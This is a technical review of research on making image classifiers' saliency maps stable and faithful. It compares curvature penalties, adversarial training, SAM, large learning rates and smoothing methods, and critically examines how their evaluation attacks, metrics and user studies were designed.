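Many explanations of large-learning-rate training assume that the randomness of SGD pushes it towards flat weights. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, argue that SGD instead prefers weights where the gradient varies little from batch to batch. They start from an earlier result that SGD with a small learning rate behaves as if it were minimising

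L(θ) + (η/4)·E‖∇L_B(θ)‖²,

where L_B is the loss on a random batch. Among weights that fit the data equally well, the second term decides.

Suppose the network has several outputs and its training labels contain random errors, with variance σⱼ² for output j. Near a minimum with squared-error loss, the sharpness is the sum of ‖∇fⱼ‖² over the outputs, where ∇fⱼ is the gradient of output j with respect to the weights. The gradient fluctuation is the same sum with each term multiplied by σⱼ². If the variance is the same for every output, minimising one sum also minimises the other. If it differs, SGD shrinks the gradients of the outputs with the noisiest labels and can let the others grow.

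Xu and colleagues solve this exactly for linear networks. The table applies their formulas to a two-layer network with two inputs and two outputs that must reproduce its input. The flattest solution has a total sharpness of 8 in every row.

| Noise in output 2 relative to output 1 | Total sharpness that SGD selects | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 8 | 2 |
| 10× | 18.7 | 8.5 |
| 100× | 146 | 72 |

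Huang and Deng also found that more uneven label noise led to sharper weights in nonlinear networks, including a transformer. When they switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the sharpening stopped, which supports their claim that batch noise causes it. They still think SGD generally favours flat weights, but accept that uneven label noise can reverse this.

A large learning rate may still help, because Xu and colleagues derive this result for small rates. They say that it does not explain the edge of stability, and suggest that very large rates might suppress the sharpening. The stability limit gives a reason to expect this. At a rate of 0.1, the limit on the largest eigenvalue is 20, so gradient descent could not settle at the solution in the last row, where that eigenvalue is 72, but it could settle at the flattest one.

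As in the earlier two-weight example, though, the saliency maps in this linear model are identical whether the total sharpness is 8 or 146. The effect of a larger learning rate on the maps of a deep nonlinear network has to be measured directly.

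## The three methods tested side by side

Most of the tests described so far covered one or two methods, and each test used its own attack and measure. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Mehrpanah and colleagues presented a comparison of a gradient-norm penalty, adversarial training and SAM using the same test. They also included ordinary training at a low and a high learning rate, and networks with smooth activation functions.

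On a ResNet-50, all three methods made the saliency maps more stable, and the curvature penalty helped most. The ranking differed on other networks, and on some of them the curvature penalty or SAM produced less stable maps than ordinary training did.

### How the comparison worked

Mehrpanah and colleagues ran their main tests on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with images of 224 by 224 pixels. They trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 vision transformer on it. They also trained a ResNet-18 and a small transformer, ViT-Tiny, on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-34 and another ViT-Tiny on STL10, whose images are 96 by 96 pixels. All the networks started from random weights. They augmented the training images with random crops, horizontal flips and Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

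For each trained network, they attacked the saliency maps of 500 images and averaged the sensitivity score R, where a lower score means a steadier map. The attack took ten steps of size 0.01 within a radius of 1, on inputs scaled so that each value had a standard deviation of about 1. These settings were the same for every method and dataset.

The ResNets used softplus as their smooth activation, and the vision transformers used GELU, which is usual for them. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained one version of each network with the smooth activation from the start, and swapped it into another version after training.

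### Scores on Imagenette

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 R | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| SAM | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activations from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |

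For the ResNet-50, a score of 0.61 means the saliency map rotates by about 36°. The curvature penalty reduced this rotation to about 6°, adversarial training to 12° and SAM to 17°. A large learning rate did as well as the penalty with no extra passes, and both also raised accuracy by six or seven points.

R can be misleading on its own. When Mehrpanah and colleagues swapped softplus into the trained ResNet-50, R fell to 0.00, the best score in the test, but accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance for ten classes.

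The differences are much smaller on the transformer. With ordinary training, its maps were about as stable as those of the penalised ResNet-50, and its scores in the table range only from 0.07 to 0.11, or about 4° to 6° of rotation.

The transformer's baseline is also unusual because Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced GELU with ReLU in every ViT-B/16 except those in the smooth-activation tests, so that they could measure the effect of activations separately. The last row of the table is therefore the standard transformer, trained at the low learning rate with none of the three methods. Its R of 0.07 matches the score for the large learning rate and is lower than the scores of all three methods on the ReLU version. The comparison does not show that any of the three would steady the gradient maps of a standard transformer.

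#### The overall ranking

Mehrpanah and colleagues ranked the methods on six criteria and added up the ranks. Four criteria were the accuracy and R of each network, and the other two were the computation per step and the number of settings to tune. A lower total is better.

| Training | Accuracy and R only | All six criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Large learning rate | 8 | 10 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 7 | 12 |
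| Adversarial training | 13 | 17 |
| Smooth activations from the start | 16 | 19 |
| Smooth activations after training | 16 | 19 |
| SAM | 16 | 20 |
| Ordinary | 18 | 20 |

The large learning rate has the highest total score because it takes little compute and needs no extra setting. On accuracy and stability alone, the curvature penalty scores one point higher. The total also ranks swapping activations after training above SAM, which is odd because the swap reduced the ResNet-50 to chance accuracy.

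### The order changes with the network and dataset

The table gives R for plain gradient maps on all six networks.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary | Penalty | Adversarial | SAM | Large learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Imagenette | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| ViT-B/16, Imagenette | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
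| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-34, STL10 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| ViT-Tiny, STL10 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

Each method has the lowest score of the three on at least one network. Only adversarial training improved on ordinary training every time, although its gain on the ResNet-50 was smaller than the curvature penalty's. The penalty made the ResNet-18's saliency maps much less stable, and SAM did the same to the ResNet-18 and to the ViT-Tiny on STL10.

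The penalty's failure on CIFAR-10 is surprising, since its weight λ was 0.1, the same as for the ResNet-50. One possible reason is that the penalty shortened the ResNet-18's gradients more than it reduced their curvature. The maps would then rotate further even though they changed less in absolute terms.

Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute the erratic STL10 results to having too little data for the transformers to converge reliably. Their tables for CIFAR-10 and STL10 omit accuracy, so a low R on these networks may have come with lower accuracy.

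The order also depends on the explanation method. These are the scores for other kinds of map from the same ResNet-50 networks on Imagenette.

| Explanation method | Ordinary | Penalty | Adversarial | SAM | Large learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
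| DeepLIFT | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

For integrated gradients, adversarial training gave the most stable maps, and SAM made them less stable than ordinary training did. SAM halved R for the plain gradient but barely changed it for gradient times input or DeepLIFT. A developer who uses integrated gradients, gradient times input or DeepLIFT therefore cannot rely on the plain-gradient result.

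#### Random perturbations

Mehrpanah and colleagues repeated the Imagenette test with random shifts instead of an attack. On the ResNet-50, SAM, the penalty and the large learning rate all scored 0.15, compared with 0.19 for adversarial training and 0.23 for ordinary training. SAM therefore looks as good as the penalty on typical changes, although its maps were much easier to attack. On the ViT-B/16, the penalty scored 0.02, SAM and adversarial training 0.04, and ordinary training 0.05.

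### How far the attack reaches

The random test also gives reason to doubt the attack. Within the same radius, the worst shift must move a map at least as far as an average one. Yet the penalised ResNet-50 scored 0.15 under random shifts and only 0.11 under attack, and the network trained at a large learning rate scored 0.15 and 0.10. With gradient times input, even the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.25 under random shifts and 0.12 under attack. Either the random shifts were longer than the attack's, or the attack missed shifts that random sampling found.

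The step size suggests that the attack often stopped before reaching the maximum radius. Mehrpanah and colleagues specify ten steps of 0.01 and a radius of 1, but not the type of step, which affects how far the attack moved.

| Type of step | Distance covered in ten steps | Reaches a radius of 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient scaled to unit length, times 0.01 | at most 0.1 | No |
| Sign of the gradient, times 0.01 | 3.9 in the first step, before clipping | Yes |
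| Gradient itself, times 0.01 | about 0.32·√R at most | No |

The first row is simple addition. In the second row, each of the 150,528 input values changes by 0.01, so one step has length 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9. The attack has to shorten the step to stay within the radius.

The third row follows from how fast the distance between the maps can grow. If that distance has slope s at some step, the attack moves by 0.01s and raises the distance by about 0.01s². If ten steps end at a score of R, their squared slopes therefore add up to about 100R. The total shift is greatest when all ten slopes are equal, which gives 0.32·√R. Even a complete reversal of the map (R = 2) would therefore involve a shift of at most about 0.45. This estimate assumes that the steps are small enough for the slope to predict each rise.

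Only sign steps would let the attack use the full radius. If the steps had unit length, the attack was shortened equally for every network, and the ranking would be informative only for shifts of up to 0.1. If Mehrpanah and colleagues used the gradient itself, the attack moved further on fragile networks than on stable ones, which would exaggerate the differences between methods. It could have covered about 0.25 on an image with an R of 0.61, but only 0.10 on an image with an R of 0.10.

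The attack may also have missed some changes because it ran directly on the ReLU networks, where its derivative does not capture the jumps in the saliency map between linear pieces. A random shift can cross into another piece by chance. Mehrpanah and colleagues kept the ReLUs to match the network that a developer would deploy. Ghorbani and colleagues also meet that aim, because they search on a smooth copy but run the final test on the original network.

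A radius of 1 is small. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, it changes each value by 0.0026 standard deviations. For ordinary photographs, that is about 0.15 on the scale of 0 to 255, so rounding the pixels to whole numbers would erase it. Wang and colleagues allowed attacks of 2 to 16 units per pixel. On CIFAR-10, whose images have far fewer pixels, the same radius changes each value seven times as much, so scores from the two datasets are not comparable.

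Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute values of R may vary with the attack settings, but say that the overall trends remain consistent.

### What the averages hide

R varies widely across the 500 images. For the ResNet-50, its standard deviation is 0.54 with both ordinary training and SAM, 0.31 with the penalty and 0.29 with adversarial training. R is almost never negative, so a standard deviation larger than the mean implies that most maps barely moved and a minority moved a lot.

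SAM's mean of 0.30 and standard deviation of 0.54 would fit a network in which the attack rotated about a quarter of the maps by nearly 80° and left the rest unchanged. The penalty's figures would fit one in which the attack rotated one map in nine by about 60°. The real distributions are surely less extreme, but the mean does not show how often a map fails, which a user with an important image needs to know. The share of maps that rotate by more than, say, 30° would be more useful.

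The averages are reliable despite the wide spreads, because 500 images is a fairly large sample. The standard error of SAM's mean is 0.54/√500, or about 0.024, so its improvement over ordinary training is far larger than chance variation between images would produce. The difference between the penalty (0.11) and the large learning rate (0.10) could easily be due to chance.

However, the significance tests in the comparison account for variation between images, not between training runs. Two networks trained the same way from different random initial weights can differ in how stable their saliency maps are. Training several networks with each method would show whether a reversal such as the one on CIFAR-10 is due to the method or to the particular network tested.

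### Settings that favoured some methods

Ordinary training and the three methods all used a low learning rate. For the ResNet-50, the ViT-B/16 and the ResNet-18, it was 100 times lower than the large rate. For the ViT-Tiny networks, it was 6 times lower on CIFAR-10, or 300 times lower with the curvature penalty, and 2 times lower on STL10.

The learning rate affects stability by itself, so the results mix its effect with that of each method. A developer using SAM would normally look for its best learning rate. That rate might be lower than the large rate but well above the baseline, which could steady the maps further. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that developers can avoid burdensome additions to the loss and changes to the architecture. The ResNet-50 results support this at the rates they used, but the researchers did not report how each method performed at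 its own best rate.

The baseline rate was also too low for the best accuracy. Raising it improved the ResNet-50's accuracy from 77% to 83%, so some of the large rate's apparent benefit may come from better tuning.

#### Very weak adversarial training

Adversarial training used a single attack step, with a perturbation limit ε of 0.0001 for the ResNet-50, 0.01 for the ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for the other networks. If ε limits the length of the shift, the ResNet-50 trained on shifts no longer than 1/10,000 of the evaluation radius, which was 1. If ε limits the change to each value, the longest possible shift is 0.0001 × 388 (the square root of the number of input values), or about 0.039, which is roughly 1/26 of the radius.

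If adversarial training limits the length of the perturbation, it adds about 0.0001·‖∇ℓ‖ to the loss, where ∇ℓ is the loss gradient with respect to the input. In the paper's gradient-norm penalty, the gradient's length is squared in one place but not in another. The unsquared version adds 0.1·‖∇ℓ‖, about a thousand times as much. If adversarial training instead limits the change to each input value, it adds at most 0.039·‖∇ℓ‖.

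If the weaker version is correct, such a small term can hardly explain why R fell from 0.61 to 0.21. The extra loss on the perturbed image may explain the drop, since adding it acts much like doubling the learning rate. An ordinary run at twice the baseline learning rate would show how much of the improvement comes from this effect.

Mehrpanah and colleagues chose ε mainly for accuracy, which favours small values. A larger ε might have produced steadier maps and a less accurate network, so the results are weak evidence about adversarial training at the strengths developers use to defend predictions.

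#### Different amounts of training

The penalised ResNet-50 took roughly four times as long as the ordinary one to reach the training loss at which the runs stopped. If some of the extra time went on more training steps, the network also saw more randomly cropped and blended versions of each image. This could help explain its seven-point gain in accuracy, since Joo and colleagues found that their penalties slightly reduced accuracy. Training an ordinary network for the same number of steps would separate the effect of the penalty from that of the extra training.

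#### Small datasets and untrained networks

Imagenette has about 9,500 training images, which is few for a vision transformer, and none of the ViT-B/16 networks exceeded 74% accuracy on its ten classes. Developers usually start such a network from pretrained weights rather than training it from scratch. Mehrpanah and colleagues leave pretrained transformers and full ImageNet to future work.

### Attention maps follow a different rule

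Attention maps, the alternative to gradient maps for vision transformers, gave a different result. Each attention layer uses query and key matrices to compare every image patch with every other. The softmax function then turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the stability of these attention weights depends on their entropy, or how evenly they are spread.

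A case with two patches shows why. Suppose the attention starts evenly split at (0.5, 0.5).

| Lowest entropy allowed | Most uneven split | Largest change an attacker can cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.14 |
| 0.33 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.57 |

Their Proposition 2 generalises this. If one layer has a higher minimum entropy than another, every attention map available to the first is also available to the second, so the largest possible change in the first is no greater than in the second. The proof assumes that an attacker can reach every map with entropy above the minimum. This may not hold in a real network, so the proposition gives an upper bound on sensitivity rather than its actual value.

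Large query and key matrices let the attention concentrate on fewer patches. Mehrpanah and colleagues cite an earlier result that the attention's minimum entropy falls roughly exponentially as the product of these matrices grows, and they found that the product grows with the learning rate. A large learning rate could therefore make attention maps easier to alter.

They tested this on Imagenette with a longer attack of 50 steps of size 0.05, which can reach the radius of 1 even with unit-length steps. The table includes two of their five attention methods. Raw attention uses only the last layer, and rollout multiplies the maps of successive layers to trace attention back to the input. The highest possible entropy is 5.27.

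| Training | R, gradient map | R, raw attention | R, rollout | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 5.26 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 5.02 |
| Adversarial training | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 5.27 |
| SAM | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 5.27 |
| Large learning rate | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 5.03 |

The curvature penalty and the large learning rate made the gradient maps more stable but more than doubled R for rollout. Both lowered the average attention entropy to that of an even spread over about 150 patches, instead of more than 190. Adversarial training kept the entropy at its maximum and slightly improved both attention maps. However, when attention is almost even across the image, a user can learn little from it about which patches mattered.

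The pattern is less clear on CIFAR-10. R for raw attention was 0.00 with both SAM and the large learning rate but 0.96 with adversarial training, yet the average entropy was 4.1588 for all three, so entropy measured this way cannot explain the difference. Scores of 0.00 after 50 steps may also mean that the attack had no useful gradient to follow, rather than that the maps could not be changed.

#### Attention without softmax

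To check that the cause was softmax forcing the attention weights to add up to 1, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced softmax with kernelised attention. This applies an activation function to the queries and keys and multiplies the results, without that constraint.

With GELU as the activation, raising the learning rate lowered R for raw attention from 0.47 to 0.33 and for rollout from 0.29 to 0.17. However, it raised R from 0.73 to 1.01 for a method that combines attention with gradients. With ReLU, softplus and two other functions, maps further from an even spread were more sensitive, as they were with softmax. Mehrpanah and colleagues can't yet explain why GELU behaves differently from softplus, a similar function.

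The improvement is also only relative to kernelised attention at the low learning rate. An ordinary softmax transformer scored 0.14 for raw attention and 0.12 for rollout, better than kernelised attention even at the large rate. Mehrpanah and colleagues present the replacement as a test of the theory, not a finished remedy. The replacement also prevents developers from reusing pretrained weights.

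### Other comparisons

A few earlier studies compared a penalty with some form of adversarial training, but none included SAM. Wang and colleagues compared SSR, their eigenvalue penalty, with PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Their cosine distances can be converted to the scale of R, because the squared distance between two unit-length maps is twice their cosine distance. Under the top-pixel attack, the converted root-mean-square values are about 0.68 for ordinary training, 0.60 for adversarial training and 0.55 for SSR. The 2026 comparison found a much larger gap in the opposite direction on CIFAR-10, with 0.18 for adversarial training and 0.57 for the gradient-norm penalty.

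The two results come from different networks, attacks and kinds of map, so they do not directly contradict each other. Wang and colleagues also trained against extremely small perturbations, so neither comparison tested adversarial training at a normal strength. Joo and colleagues did not test this either, because the adversarial method in their comparison did not search for inputs that raise the loss.

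The results for smooth activations also differ. On CIFAR-10, Dombrowski and colleagues gained more from a weak Hessian penalty than from a smoother softplus. In the 2026 comparison, softplus lowered R for the ResNet-18 from 0.35 to 0.08, while the gradient-norm penalty raised it. The type of penalty may explain this, because only the Hessian penalty acts directly on the curvature of the class score. Dombrowski and colleagues also used a different test, based on random noise.

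Chen and colleagues' ranking method, R2ET, outperformed both Hessian penalties and adversarial training in their own tests. They also found that attacks aimed directly at the ranking of features disturbed explanations more than attacks that maximise a distance. The attack used to measure R maximises a distance, so a network with a low R could still lose many of the top features in its explanations to an attacker who targets them.

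## Whether a more stable map is a better explanation

A saliency map that is the same for every input has perfect explanation robustness but gives the user no information about any prediction. A network can also score well on stability because it has stopped working. In the 2026 comparison, the ResNet-50 with activations swapped after training had an R of 0.00, but its accuracy was no better than chance. The same swap gave the ViT-B/16 the lowest R of any version of that model, 0.06, and the lowest accuracy, 59%.

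Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that a single robustness measure can mislead in this way, so they also report accuracy, training time and design constraints. These checks would reveal a collapsed network, but they would not show whether a stable map misdescribes an accurate network.

### Measuring faithfulness

A map is faithful if the features it highlights are the ones the model actually used. This is hard to check directly, because nobody knows in advance which features a deep network uses. Yeh and colleagues instead test how well the map predicts the effect of changing the input. Their infidelity measure is

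E[ ( I·m(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ],

where m(x) is the map and I is a random change subtracted from the input. The dot product I·m(x) is the fall in output that the map predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better.

In the two-variable example, f = x₁ + ½k·x₂², the gradient map at the origin is (1, 0). If I is (0.1, 0), the gradient map correctly predicts a fall of 0.1, while a constant map of zeros predicts no change, so its squared error is 0.01. If I is (0, 0.1), the gradient map predicts no change, but f rises by 0.05 when k = 10 and by 0.005 when k = 1. The gradient map's squared error is therefore 100 times larger at the higher curvature.

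Infidelity depends on which changes to the input the tester chooses. Yeh and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is the best possible map for infinitely small changes to one feature at a time. By that standard, a gradient map is perfectly faithful at every input, even if an attacker can easily change it. For a single large change from the input to a fixed baseline, the best maps are those whose contributions add up to the total change in output, as they do in integrated gradients.

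### When smoothing makes a map more faithful

Yeh and colleagues also study smoothed maps, which average the maps of many inputs near x. SmoothGrad, a common version, averages over copies of the input with Gaussian noise. They prove that the smoothed map's max-sensitivity is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original maps nearby. Their result for faithfulness has conditions:

infidelity after smoothing ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity nearby.

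C₁ is small if the model's response to the change I varies little between nearby inputs, relative to the size of the map's errors. C₂ is at most 1 and is small if the errors at nearby inputs cancel. With C₁ = 0.01, for example, the bound guarantees an improvement on the nearby average if C₂ is below 0.8. The theorem allows C₁ up to about 0.71, but the bound only makes sense below 0.25, where the denominator is positive.

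To illustrate the benefit of averaging, they use a function whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow bands. At the point (20, 11.9) the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that the second feature has no effect. Yet raising that feature by 4 raises the output from 16 to 18. Averaging the gradient over a wide area gives about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts the rise of 2. But for a change too small to leave the band, the original gradient is right and the averaged map is wrong.

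The table gives their results for real networks, averaged over 50 images per dataset. The infidelity test removed random square patches from each image.

| Dataset | Map | Max-sensitivity, original | Max-sensitivity, smoothed | Infidelity, original | Infidelity, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gradient times input | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| MNIST | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.26 | 1.88 | 1.72 |
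| CIFAR-10 | Gradient times input | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated gradients | 1.08 | 0.90 | 16.03 | 15.90 |
| ImageNet | Gradient times input | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet | Integrated gradients | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Smoothing never made sensitivity or infidelity worse, but it did not improve them equally. On ImageNet, it halved sensitivity but lowered infidelity by only about 4%. On CIFAR-10, smoothing the gradient times input lowered infidelity by 13% and left sensitivity unchanged.

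Too much smoothing also makes a map less faithful. As Yeh and colleagues widened the averaging radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose. On ImageNet, the most faithful map they tested was also the least stable. They designed it to minimise infidelity for removed squares, and it had an infidelity of 0.04, about a sixth of the gradient's, but a sensitivity of 1.33.

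They also tested whether people could tell from a map what a model relied on. Each image showed a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One model used the picture and another used the caption, and 16 participants had to identify which from the map. Smoothing lowered the gradient map's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but participants were right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 47% for the original map. A map optimised for removing one half of the image had almost no infidelity, and participants were right 88% of the time. That map was tailored to the question, and each accuracy figure comes from only 32 answers.

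#### When a sudden change is the right answer

Some users want to know what they could change to get a different decision. Researchers call this recourse. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that, for some continuous models, no map can both provide recourse wherever it is possible and change continuously with the input.

A training method that removes every abrupt change in a saliency map can remove useful information. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose score on a single feature is below 2 or above 4, and applicants can change their score by at most 1.1. Someone at 2.5 has to lower their score, and someone at 3.5 has to raise it. Everyone in between can also reach approval, so the map should always give them a direction. But a map that moves continuously from negative to positive must pass through zero, where it gives no direction.

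### Adversarial training with a filter inside the network

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026), Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi argue that adversarial training makes maps more stable in one sense and less stable in another. They trained three versions of a network on each of Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette: one with ordinary training, one with PGD adversarial training, and one with PGD training plus a three-step smoothing block after the first convolutional or residual block.

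1. Blur each channel of the feature map (the grid of activations that a layer produces) with a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter.
2. Mix the blurred channels with learned weights.
3. Add the result to the original feature map.

The block reweights the smooth part of the signal but does not remove the fine detail, because the original activations stay in the sum.

They scored the maps of 1,000 test images per dataset, all of which the three networks classified correctly, on four measures.

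- **Sparsity:** the Gini index, which is 0 if every pixel has the same importance and approaches 1 if a single pixel has all of it.
- **Input-side stability:** the structural similarity between the maps of an image and a noisy copy with the same predicted class.
- **Output-side stability:** relative output stability (ROS), the largest relative change in the map divided by the change in the logits, over nearby images with the same predicted class. Lower is better.
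- **Faithfulness:** ROAD, which removes the pixels ranked highest by the map, fills the gaps using neighbouring pixels, and records how far the model's performance falls. A larger fall is better.

Each cell below gives the score for ordinary training, then adversarial training, then adversarial training with the filter.

| Dataset and map | Sparsity | ROS | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient | 0.54, 0.74, 0.73 | 11.03, 13.12, 11.77 | 0.22, 0.21, 0.23 |
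| Fashion-MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.77, 0.83, 0.82 | 7.26, 9.19, 8.56 | 0.32, 0.31, 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.49, 0.68, 0.67 | 2.33, 2.55, 2.54 | 0.20, 0.23, 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 0.61, 0.71, 0.71 | 4.25, 4.48, 4.36 | 0.42, 0.49, 0.49 |
| Imagenette, gradient | 0.51, 0.53, 0.54 | 2.74, 2.88, 2.77 | 0.13, 0.13, 0.19 |
| Imagenette, integrated gradients | 0.63, 0.66, 0.67 | 5.56, 5.60, 5.57 | 0.33, 0.40, 0.38 |

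Adversarial training made every map sparser and made the maps more stable under noise. But it raised ROS in all six rows, by 1% to 27%. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can leave maps that change even when the outputs barely do. The filter improved stability under noise further and lowered ROS in every row, though never to the level of ordinary training. One of these scores is uncertain, because a second table gives 4.16 instead of 4.36 for integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, and 4.16 would be better than ordinary training.

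The rise in ROS does not necessarily mean the maps changed more. Adversarial training makes a network's outputs respond less to input changes, which shrinks the denominator of ROS. If the map changed half as much as before and the logits a third as much, ROS would rise by 50%. ROS also divides each pixel's change by its original importance, so pixels with almost no importance can dominate the score, and sparser maps have more such pixels. The better structural similarity under noise suggests that the maps may have become steadier in absolute terms.

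The filter's effect on ROS is also doubtful. The published formula sets the width of the Gaussian at about five pixels for a CIFAR-10 image, so the weights over a 3 by 3 grid are nearly equal, with 11.4% at the centre and 11.0% at each corner. The filter is therefore almost the same as the mean filter that Bhusal and colleagues tested as an alternative. Yet for integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST, ROS was 8.56 with the Gaussian filter and 10.18 with the mean filter, compared with 9.19 for adversarial training alone. Chance differences between training runs may be as large as the effect of the filter.

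The filter block's position also mattered. For gradient maps on CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone raised ROS by 0.22. Placing the filter after the first residual block gave a rise of 0.21, but placing it after the second or third gave 0.23 or 0.24, slightly worse than no filter.

The adversarially trained networks were also less accurate. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from about 90% to 80%, with or without the filter. On Imagenette it fell from 96.3% to 70.8%, and to 66.6% with the filter.

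#### What 65 participants preferred

Bhusal and colleagues showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student rated maps from all three networks for 20 images on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), without knowing which network had produced each map.

| Statement or choice | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with filter |
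|---|---|---|---|
| The map is sufficient to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| I trust the classification, based on the map | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible, side by side | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Most of the rise in the ratings came from adversarial training. The filter added 0.34 points to the sufficiency rating but only 0.06 to the trust rating. Participants called the ordinary maps noisy and those from adversarial training sharper but incomplete.

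Unlike the bird and frog experiment, this study did not test whether participants could tell from a map what the network had used. Participants placed more trust in the networks that were about ten percentage points less accurate. The ratings show that people found the maps clearer, but a clear map can give them unjustified confidence in a model.

### Whether common measures overstate fragility

Kamath and colleagues argue that much of the reported fragility comes from the way researchers measure it. Top-k overlap counts a pixel as lost even if the importance has moved to the pixel next to it. If a highlighted line one pixel wide moves sideways by one pixel, the overlap is zero, although a viewer would hardly notice the change. They found that random noise can lower top-k overlap as much as a deliberate attack does.

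The lenient overlap in their ImageNet test belongs to a family of measures called LENS. Let S be the top k pixels before the attack, T the top k after it, and N(S) the pixels within w rows and w columns of any pixel in S. Ordinary overlap is |S ∩ T|/k, and the lenient version is |N(S) ∩ T|/k. A second version expands T instead of S. They also adapt rank correlation by first averaging each pixel's importance with that of its neighbours.

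In one flower photograph, the top pixels of the saliency maps before and after an attack overlapped by 14% on the ordinary measure. Allowing shifts of one pixel raised the overlap to 25% or 37%, depending on which set of top pixels was expanded, and allowing shifts of two pixels raised it to 40% or 62%. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, integrated-gradients maps kept about 40% of their top pixels on the ordinary measure and over 90% when shifts of one pixel counted as matches.

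Chance matches also raise the lenient scores on MNIST, as they do on ImageNet. Kamath and colleagues prove that widening the window can never increase the measured distance between two maps. They used the top 100 pixels of each 784-pixel MNIST image, so two unrelated maps with randomly scattered top pixels would score about 70%, compared with 13% if only exact matches counted. A score above 90% is therefore better than chance, but by much less than it appears.

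They also propose choosing top pixels that are not close together, because a map concentrated on one small area is easier to disrupt. In the flower photograph, this spacing and a two-pixel allowance together raised the overlap from 14% to 95%. The spacing also spreads the pixels' windows over more of the image, which makes chance matches more likely.

Finally, they showed people pairs of maps, one for an original flower photograph and one for a perturbed copy. They counted 70% of the results as agreeing with the lenient measure and 30% with ordinary overlap. The 70% includes people who thought the maps looked the same, people who saw a difference but found both maps relevant, and people who preferred the perturbed map.

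#### Whether a defence is still needed

Given this critique, a low top-k overlap is not enough to show that a model needs a defence. R has a similar weakness, because it also compares maps pixel by pixel. Moving the one-pixel line sideways gives an R of 1.41, the same as for two maps that highlight entirely different objects. Training methods may therefore achieve some of their gains on R by reducing shifts that no user would notice.

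The critique does not account for attacks that move importance to another part of the image. Ghorbani and colleagues moved the focus from a truck to the cloud above it, and Dombrowski and colleagues gave a dog the saliency map of a cat. Both changes were far larger than a few pixels. Kamath and colleagues mainly tested attacks designed to lower ordinary overlap. When they aimed an attack at their own measure, it did less damage than the original attack, but they say that such attacks may need fundamentally different ideas. Their result is therefore weak evidence that the maps would survive a better attack.

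Small spatial shifts are also specific to images. The features in a loan application have no spatial layout, and moving importance between income and postcode changes the explanation completely.

### Explaining the same model or training another

SmoothGrad changes only the explanation, so the deployed model keeps its weights, accuracy and predictions. The smoothed map describes that model's average behaviour around an input. Adversarial training, curvature penalties, SAM and the feature-map filter all produce a different network, although the filter, like SmoothGrad, works by smoothing. A more stable map from the new network describes the new network's decisions. If an existing model has refused someone a loan, a map from a retrained model cannot explain that refusal, even if the retrained model would also refuse the loan.

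On Imagenette, adversarial training lowered accuracy by more than 25 percentage points, so the adversarially trained network misclassified more than a quarter of the images that the ordinary one got right. Bhusal and colleagues compared maps only for images that every network classified correctly, which excludes those images.

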